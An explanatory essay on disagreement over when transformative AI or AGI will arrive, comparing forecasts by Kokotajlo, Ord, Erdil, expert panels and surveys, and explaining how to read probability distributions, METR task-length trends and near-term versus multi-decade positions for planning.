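# Disagreement over when transformative AI will arrive, and how to plan when the date is unknown

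## What an AI timeline is and how the debate reached its present form

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI researchers, company executives, economists and professional forecasters all publish timelines, and their dates range from the next year or two to the middle of the century and beyond. Some people doubt that the question is well posed, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades.

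The disagreement matters because people have to act before anyone settles it. A minister might have to decide whether to set up an agency to oversee AI, a funder how fast to spend an endowment, and a student whether to start a five-year doctorate. Each might ask well-informed people when AI will transform the world and hear "2028", "2038" and "2045". If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the student will still be writing the thesis and the agency may barely have hired its staff. If it arrives in 2045, the student has time for the doctorate and a good part of a career, and an agency designed around today's companies and models may be out of date long before anyone needs it.

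All three years come from real forecasts, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The forecasts answer different questions, so the years alone don't show how much the forecasters disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord gives even odds that AI will be changing civilisation by 2038. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives even odds that AI will have fully automated remote work by 2045.

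### What is supposed to arrive

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. Ord's Forethought essay gives three examples of where the threshold might lie: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He sets the bar this high because most people working on AI want their plans to succeed before such a point, since anything that comes to fruition afterwards is likely to be badly disrupted. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he described the threshold as the deadline for alignment work.

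Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, but usage varies. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, sets a somewhat higher bar, describing AGI as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best existing models should count as AGI, a claim he considers debatable. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term. In Toner (2025), *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, she prefers "human-level AI" because it sounds vaguer and so prompts readers to ask "human-level at what?". One reader commented on the essay that AGI had arrived in 2022 and that developers had only been extending it since.

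Ord argues that forecasting AGI can be useful even if people cannot agree whether it is already here. He compares the situation to hikers climbing a mountain that rises through the clouds. The haze thickens gradually, so they cannot agree on when they enter the cloud, yet at some point they are plainly inside it, and later plainly above it. The idea of the cloud is still useful because it leads them to rope themselves together before visibility falls. A concept with a blurred edge is most useful for planning while people are still some way off, and becomes least useful at the edge itself.

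A reader of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected that Ord's three examples differ a good deal from one another and that each adds its own vagueness: people may argue for years over whether AI "could" take over, and nobody has said how to tell the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed. Ord conceded both points but saw no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. A forecast of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, for example, would require a further forecast of how that date relates to the deadline people care about. It would also depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

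The reply works well for planning. It is less useful for checking afterwards who was right, and it doesn't solve the problem that the thresholds could be reached years apart. Ord gives a reason they might be. He told Wiblin that even an extraordinarily intelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate who lacks experience, relationships and trust, and might need anything from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. AI could then be dangerous well before it put half the population out of work, so a minister of labour and a minister of defence would be right to ask for different dates.

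### A timeline as a probability distribution

Once the event is defined, a timeline in the strict sense is a person's probability distribution over the date at which it happens. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster has 100 tickets, each worth one percentage point, to place on the years in which she thinks transformative AI might arrive. She puts 2 on 2027, 3 on 2028, 5 on 2029, 6 on 2030, 7 on 2031, 6 on 2032, 5 on 2033, 4 each on 2034 and 2035, 3 each on 2036 and 2037, and 2 on 2038, for a total of 50. She spreads another 40 between 2039 and 2100, with no more than 2 on any year and the last of them on 2100. She keeps the final 10 for the possibility that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

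Her *mode*, the year with the tallest pile, is 2031. Her *median*, the date by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely, is 2038. Her *80% interval* runs from 2029, when her running total reaches 10 tickets, to 2100, when it reaches 90. Her *non-arrival probability*, the share she assigns to the threshold being crossed after the period considered or never, is 10%. If she had held back 20 tickets, the total would never have reached 90, and her interval would have had no end date within the century. If she had held back 60, she would also have had no median before 2100.

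The mode and the median are seven years apart here because the distribution has a long right tail, since AI cannot arrive before now but could arrive very late. Only 23 of her 100 tickets are on 2031 or earlier, so she thinks AI will probably not have arrived by the end of her "most likely year". Real forecasts show the same pattern. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

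This caused trouble for *AI 2027*. Many people took the year in the title as a prediction, and a reader in the *Broad Timelines* discussion thought it "a bit disingenuous" to name a scenario after a year earlier than its authors' medians. A co-author answered that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. He added that he saw nothing wrong with choosing the mode if the authors were open about it. Another participant compared the choice to planning a project, where a person might write out steps that add up to four months but expect the work to take six, because something usually goes wrong. Both numbers are honest, but a listener who mistakes the first for a forecast will be disappointed. Ord expects some people to consider the forecasters discredited when 2027 passes uneventfully.

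There is no settled way to explain a probability distribution to someone who dislikes statistics. One participant suggested giving the dates by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely, but another doubted that his friends would understand this. Ord suggested saying something to the effect that leading forecasters cannot rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This gives a minister much more information than a single year does, in a form the minister can use.

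A minister who is told that the experts do not know may also misuse that answer by assuming whichever date suits him, so long as some expert finds it credible. In the conversation with Wiblin, Ord compares the situation to a town beside a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan, because one year is too short to build defences, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better than picking a convenient date, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI has almost arrived.

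### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

For years, people in this debate have classed themselves as having "short" or "long" timelines. The dates those words refer to have changed, so older arguments are easy to misread.

Toner recalls that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, having short timelines meant believing that extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within a lifetime, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. Even that was a bold claim, and she points to a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI being developed by 2036. People with short timelines argued that work should begin at once because safety research, international agreement and better security at AI companies could take decades. People with long timelines replied that nothing suggested very advanced AI would arrive in, say, the next 30 years. They wanted attention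 to go to the faults of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions.

By April 2025, when Toner published her essay, the heads of AI companies were giving timelines of a few years, and many established sceptics were giving timelines of 10 or 20. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that year that systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year span, according to a graph that Ord reproduces. A sceptic who says "not for 15 years" today is therefore giving a timeline that once would have placed him among the alarmed. He may still think the alarm is overdone, but he can no longer conclude on the old grounds that preparation is premature, because that argument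 assumed there were 30 years or more left.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Toner's essay thought the shift held only for people Toner knew in technology circles. The commenter said that two months earlier, someone had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon take over their jobs. The physicists laughed, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes". The commenter suggested that the physicists might not know the latest models, or that people in technology might not know physics and so underrate what the job demands.

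A reader on Toner's site raised a different doubt, citing a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe that current approaches would achieve AGI. That is weaker evidence about dates than it looks, because a researcher can think today's methods insufficient and still expect someone to find better ones soon. There are also signs that timelines are shortening outside the companies. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers who present at the main AI conferences, asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Ord, the time they expected this to take fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023, though their combined 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries. Toner's account fits people who follow AI closely, but a minister who consults more widely will still meet people who laugh at the prospect of AGI.

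Words like "short" and "long" change meaning over time, so it is safer to define timelines in years. A near-term position puts the median arrival date within about five years, a decade-scale position puts it about five to fifteen years away, and a multi-decade position puts it later than that.

### AI progress to late 2026

By late 2026 AI was advancing fastest on work whose results a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, grades tasks by how long they take people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The length of task that leading models can complete had been doubling about every four months, according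 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models' judgment lagged behind. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Earlier that month METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. Its central estimate, quoted by The Indian Express, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI, although human researchers remained in charge.

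The size of that speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

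Forecasters disagree about how strong this evidence is. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that METR's findings had led many people to expect earlier dates. He wrote that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might be less than a year away. In the same month Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argued that the tasks models complete in real work there are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening.

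The trend line is open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Even a forecaster who extended the line correctly would still need to know what length of task corresponds to AGI, and as Ord told Wiblin in July, nobody knows that.

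## Making forecasts comparable before comparing them

Before asking why one person says 2028 and another says 2045, it helps to check that they are forecasting the same event. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord and Wiblin agree that people often are not. Wiblin said that he used to talk about timelines to AGI, now talks more about timelines to recursive self-improvement, and has been as vague as anyone about which he means. This vagueness can lead two people who agree to think that they disagree. It can also make one person's dates seem to move from year to year when only the event being forecast has changed.

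Four questions to anyone who gives a date will clear up most of this:

1. What event does the date refer to?
2. Is the event a capability (something AI is able to do) or an effect (something AI has changed in the world)?
3. What conditions does the forecast assume?
4. Which number from the forecaster's probability distribution is the date?

### What event does the date refer to?

Many of the events that people forecast fit on a rough ladder. One of the lowest rungs is an automated coder, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A higher rung is AI that could replace people in 99% of current fully remote jobs, including many whose results are harder to check than code. A still higher one is AI at least as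 good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the event in Kokotajlo's forecast. The top rung is economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, roughly double the usual US rate. Erdil and Matthew Barnett chose that event when they compared timelines on a podcast for Epoch AI, where Barnett was also a researcher.

Someone could expect an automated coder in 2029 and 5% growth in 2045 without contradiction. But if she calls both "AGI", her listeners will think she has changed her mind.

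The order of the rungs on the ladder is uncertain. A LessWrong reader of Forethought's essay thought Ord's three examples of transformative AI could arrive in several different orders, and said that a proper forecast would need three separate but related distributions. AI has already acquired some abilities in an order that surprised people. Ord told Wiblin that ten years ago he would have expected a system that could prove new mathematical results at an expert's level to also be able to run a café. Current models can prove such results but can't run a café at a profit.

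Small differences in the event being forecast can matter too. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In the conversation with Barnett, in about spring 2025, Erdil said AI able to do any job that could *in principle* be done remotely was about 30 years away, so around 2055. He may have changed his mind between the two statements, but the second event is also broader, because it includes jobs that people now do in person but could do from home.

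Wording can change the answer even when two questions seem to describe the same event. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys by Grace and colleagues, asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when all occupations will be fully automatable. In the 2023 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2047 date.

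AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the new dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The gap had narrowed to 56 years, which is still too large to ignore. According to AI Impacts, the reason is unclear, and differences in definition and phrasing may be part of it. One guess is that a question about occupations makes people picture surgeons and judges, while a question about tasks does not.

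So it would be a mistake to quote either year as "what AI researchers think" without giving the question they were asked. The surveys are more useful for tracking change, because wording can't explain why answers to the same question shifted. On the question about tasks, the date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024, which cut the expected wait from 45 years to 18.

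Survey results also depend on who replied. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at such venues. According to the review of forecasting methods, surveys of AI researchers may also attract people who are optimistic about their own field. Nobody knows how far these two biases offset each other.

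### Is the event a capability or an effect?

A forecaster can expect an automated coder soon and economic growth above 5% a year much later, because an AI capability affects growth only after companies put it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor think this takes decades.

One person's forecasts for AI capabilities and for their economic effects can be years apart. Barnett put the capabilities sufficient for economic growth of 30% a year at 10 to 15 years away, or perhaps less, but his median for the growth itself was about 20 years, or slightly longer. One reason for the gap is that he was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce such growth at all.

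That doubt makes the median date for growth later than the median date for the capability, even with no time allowed for companies to adopt the technology. If we take 75% as his figure and assume that any growth follows the capability immediately, the chance of growth by a given date is three-quarters of the chance of the capability by that date. When the capability is 50% likely, growth is only 37.5% likely. Growth reaches 50% when the capability reaches about 67%, since 0.75 × 0.67 is roughly 0.5.

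Erdil and Barnett also disagree about when growth will exceed 5% a year. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, or about 2060, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away, or about 2035 to 2040. Both gave medians for the same effect, so the gap of 20 years or more comes from what they believe about AI and the economy.

### What conditions does the forecast assume?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also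 cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The survey's median date is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Multiplying each of those probabilities by 0.8 removes the assumption. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% at a later date, when the conditional probability is 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

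| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The 2057 date is an estimate, about halfway between 2050 and 2065, because 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%. If more of the probability falls early in that period, the true median is somewhat sooner. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does arrive by then, so their overall chance of arrival by 2047 is about 40%.

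These results are also approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose a panel has three members. Ana gives a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 30% chance that it comes by 2050. Ben gives 80% and 50%. Chloe gives 40% and 75%, because she thinks current methods will either work fairly soon or not at all. The panel's medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 28.5%, 40% and 30%, with a median of 30%. An exact answer requires multiplying each person's two numbers before taking the median.

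A median expert's probabilities also leave out much of the panel's overall uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the total variation in answers came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts, and the rest from disagreement between experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question also counts AGI only when most panelists agree that it exists, and they might take years to agree. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's earlier post about the panel, found an error that arose from asking panelists to predict what the panel would say, and the institute revised the post. The definition of AGI is not entirely consistent either. A footnote to the 2026 results describes it as AI outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the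 90th percentile.

Other forecasts have unstated conditions. Ord worries that many forecasters are estimating when people *could* build transformative AI if work carried on as usual, while their listeners hear a forecast of when it *will* exist. If governments imposed a moratorium and 2040 passed without transformative AI, such a forecaster could say the prediction was right but the moratorium got in the way. Ord dislikes this partly because nobody could ever show the forecast to be wrong.

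Wiblin defended the "could" version, arguing that the date by which people could build transformative AI is also the date by which they need to be able to decide together whether to go ahead. Ord replied that which version to use depends on the decision. A researcher might be choosing between refining today's alignment methods and looking for fundamentally different ones that offer better guarantees. If a moratorium would give her another ten years, she should take that into account, because the search for new methods might then have time to succeed.

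The same multiplication converts a forecast of when people could build AGI into a forecast of when they will. Ord thinks there is at least a 10% chance that deliberate restraint will prevent AGI from arriving by 2040. If he is right, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance that people could build AGI by 2040 should give at most a 45% chance that they will. A forecast that assumes the fastest technically feasible progress may need a larger correction, because companies can also slow down for lack of money or customers. Very late dates are also ambiguous. Wiblin pointed out that someone who allows for arrival after 2050 might mean that the technology is very hard, or that a war between the United States and China might destroy civilisation first.

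Metaculus has two questions that people quote as its forecast for AGI. One is about when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive, and the other is about when the first general AI system will arrive. Forecasters give the weakly general system the earlier date. To count as weakly general, a single system must do well on a set of language tests, a mathematics exam and an old video game. To count as general, it must also show skill in the physical world, including assembling a model car. Forecasters who agree completely could therefore still give dates years apart for the two systems. Each question also requires someone to test the system and announce the result, so the dates depend partly on whether anyone does so.

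### Which number is the date?

When a forecaster names a single year, it might be their mode, as Kokotajlo's 2028 is, their median, or the edge of an interval. Ord observes that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

A median can also stay the same while the rest of the forecast changes. In Ord's Forethought essay, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ended some time after 2050. Ord told Wiblin that by July 2026 the interval ran from nine months to 14 years away, ending in 2040, with the median still about four years away. If both sets of figures refer to the same event, Kokotajlo had become a good deal more confident that AI would not take decades, and anyone who followed only his median would have missed the change.

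People can seem to disagree when they are describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Some warn that AI could transform the world within a few years, and others reply that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years. Ord accepts both statements, because his distribution gives early arrival a substantial chance but makes later arrival more likely.

When forecasters give probabilities for particular years, it is often better to compare their forecasts at the same probability than to look for a median. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of ...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2022 forecast by superforecasters at the company Good Judgment. They gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave it about a 40% chance by 2047, 23 years earlier. Part of that gap comes from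 the two groups' different definitions of AGI, but part of it probably reflects a change of opinion, since the 2022 forecast came before ChatGPT.

### Four forecasts side by side

The table applies the four questions to dates that a minister might hear in a single week.

| Forecast | Year heard | Event | Conditions | What the year is | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | 2028 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (capability) | Possibly no moratorium | Mode | 2030 |
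| Ord, in Forethought | 2038 | AI could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of progress (capability and effect) | None | Median | 2038 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists (capability) | Happens before 2100 | Conditional median | About 2057 |
| Erdil, in Erdil and Barnett | About 2060 | Growth above 5% a year (effect) | None stated | Median | About 2060 |

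Kokotajlo and Erdil seem to be 32 years apart. Two of those years come from comparing a mode with a median. Another 5 to 15 arise because Erdil was asked about growth rather than the automation of remote work, for which his median was 2045 in one statement and about 2055 in another. Most of the remaining 15 to 25 years is probably real disagreement about capability. In 2023 both men forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median at about that time was 2027, while Erdil recalls that his was some 40 years away.

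Kokotajlo and Ord might not disagree. The gap between their dates shrinks from ten years to eight once both are medians, and the dates are for different events. One person could believe that AI will match top experts in 2030 and double the rate of progress by 2038. Ord's view that a brilliant AI would still need work experience allows for such a gap. To find out whether Kokotajlo and Ord disagree, someone would have to ask Ord when he expects AI to match top experts.

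The gap between Ord and the panel's experts widens from 12 years to about 19. Ord gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2038, whereas the experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, even though their event does not require AI to have sped up technological progress. The panel's need to agree may account for a few of those years. The rest looks like a real disagreement about how soon AI will be able to do most desk work.

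## The near-term, decade-scale and multi-decade positions

Even when their dates refer to comparable events, Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by 15 years or more because they disagree about what will cause AI to improve, and most of all about recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over AI research and make it much faster, which would make everything else happen sooner. Erdil expects shortages of computing power and real-world data to hold research back, however many AI researchers a company can run. Ord thinks explosive progress is credible but unlikely.

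### The near-term position: AI takes over AI research

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts of this kind. In the project's August 2026 forecasts, Brendan Halstead gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Kokotajlo expects one sooner, with a median of mid-2028 as of April. His median for AGI was still about 2030 in July. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

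Amodei has given similar dates in less detail. According to Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Amodei thought AI might be only two or three years from surpassing "almost all humans at almost everything", which points to 2027 or 2028. Neither this estimate nor his near-certainty about 2030 is a full probability distribution.

The argument for near-term dates starts from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. After METR revised its tests in early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about ten times a year. At that rate, if AI can do a day's work now, it could do two working weeks' worth in a year and about five months' worth in two years. Before long, it could do any coding task that a software engineer can. An AI company could then run thousands of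 automated coders on its own research and go on to automate the rest of the research, such as choosing which experiments to run. The better AI that resulted would speed up the research further.

The task length required of an automated coder is as uncertain as the length that corresponds to AGI. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length, for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite length would be enough. Growth in the task length that models can manage may also slow. Companies cannot keep multiplying the share of their spending on computing power that goes to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that share became sizable.

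For these reasons the group now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in spring 2028.

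Today's uplift is hard to measure. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which Kokotajlo thinks is probably too high, while an earlier METR study found an uplift as low as 1.04. If the forecast started from 1.04, it would require almost nine doublings, and the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it by nearly as much.

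The group also made a forecast from AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three and admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views.

### How the AI Futures medians moved

The group's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The 2025 figures come from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk that the group wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor. They are for strong AGI, which the essay defines as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and are for the automated coder, which should arrive earlier, so the middle two rows of the table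 are not directly comparable.

| When they made the forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Later in 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The forecasters attribute the 2025 change in their forecasts to events since *AI 2027* came out and to improvements in their model. The original model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly more demanding than the automated coder, but Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had chosen 2030 to allow for unnoticed mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

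In early 2026, new models stayed on the fast trend in task length. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his judgment of what an automated coder must manage, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks. If task length doubles every four months, that change accounts for roughly six months, or a third, of his 18-month shift.

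A minister who had planned around Kokotajlo's latest median would have had to change the plan twice in about a year. Both shifts in the median were small compared with the width of the 80% interval, so they don't justify dismissing the forecasts, but they do show the risk of basing a plan on the median alone.

### Does the trend hold in real work?

Naam's data from inside AI companies are the best evidence against extrapolating the benchmark trend. According to Naam, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for faulty or ambiguous tasks. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR had expected some gap, perhaps as much as tenfold, because its task lengths are based on the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the particular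 field would finish much sooner.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay AI by only about 20 months if task length doubles every four months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up for such differences. His more serious claim is that the length of real tasks completed at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, near-term forecasts based on task length would be far too early.

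Naam's comparison covers only a few months at one company, which changed its method of measurement during that time. AI can also speed up research a good deal by doing short tasks, because a researcher can divide a long project into pieces and hand many of them to AI. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against AI soon running whole research projects alone than against AI speeding up the people who run them.

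### The decade-scale position: an unknown distance and slowing inputs

Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel both think that AI might transform the world very soon but will probably take longer. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a century away. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work by 2032 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He expects AI that learns on the job to change the economy very quickly, because copies of one system could work in every occupation and pool what they learned.

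When Patel forecast 2032, that year was seven years away. It is now between five and six years away, so someone who still holds his forecast would be close to the near-term position without having changed their mind.

Ord first argues that benchmarks reveal little about how far AI still has to go. AI has repeatedly gone from poor to near-perfect results on a test that seemed to be the last one, only for people to notice another ability that it lacked. This may happen once more or ten more times. His example is mathematics. Until the 20th century, mathematicians spent something like half their time on numerical calculations, which calculators then took over. Software later took over most routine algebra. AI can now prove new theorems, but Ord has not seen it invent a new branch of mathematics, and he doubts that it can tell which questions are worth asking.

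The inputs to AI progress also can't keep growing as they have. Patel notes that the computing power used to train leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year. At that rate it would grow about a thousandfold in five years and a millionfold in ten, and companies would run short of chips, electricity and money long before then. After 2030, he argues, progress will have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers will already have found the easiest improvements. Ord adds that some of the early growth came from moving existing chips to AI, which companies can do only once. Text is limited too, since each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what people have already written.

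AI has improved fastest at work that can be checked, such as mathematics, because a model can attempt a problem repeatedly and training reinforces whatever worked. Most jobs can't be checked this way. Ord says an AI learning by this method would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one.

Patel's main concern is that current models do not learn from experience as employees do. He compares using one to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, where the teacher sends each student away after one mistake and writes notes for the next, who has to play from the notes alone. Patel had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast and still hired a person to tidy up transcripts, because a person would learn his preferences. Two Anthropic researchers had told him that AI could automate white-collar work within five years even if the technology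 stopped improving. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in that case.

The decade-scale position depends most on these obstacles lasting for years. An *AI 2027* co-author replied to Patel that they seriously disagreed only about learning on the job. He expected AI to be able to do this by the end of 2028, because by then AI would be doing much of the research, and an advance that seemed due in 2032 could arrive within months.

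Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made an objection that does not depend on recursive self-improvement. He shared Patel's estimate that dramatic change would start around 2032, but thought that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples to learn from. Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and AI is improving at both. If he is right, learning on the job may not require a breakthrough.

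Patel partly answers this in his essay. Teaching models to reason by rewarding correct answers looks simple in hindsight, yet two years passed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1, its first model trained this way. This is a good reason to expect human researchers to take several years to solve a harder problem, but it is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to do the research.

Ord's point about hidden layers also allows for early arrival, because there may be only one layer left. He accepts this and says he cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months. His argument supports wide uncertainty better than it supports 2038 in particular.

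### The multi-decade position: AI has to grow with the economy

In April 2025, Erdil estimated that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, and gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten. The 20-year estimate matches the 2045 date that Ord still quotes for him.

Erdil thinks revenue is a better trend to extrapolate than benchmark scores or how impressive models seem. No benchmark measures how much of the economy's remote work AI can do, and nobody knows how impressive a model has to seem before it can do most of that work. He estimates that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing at its recent average percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years.

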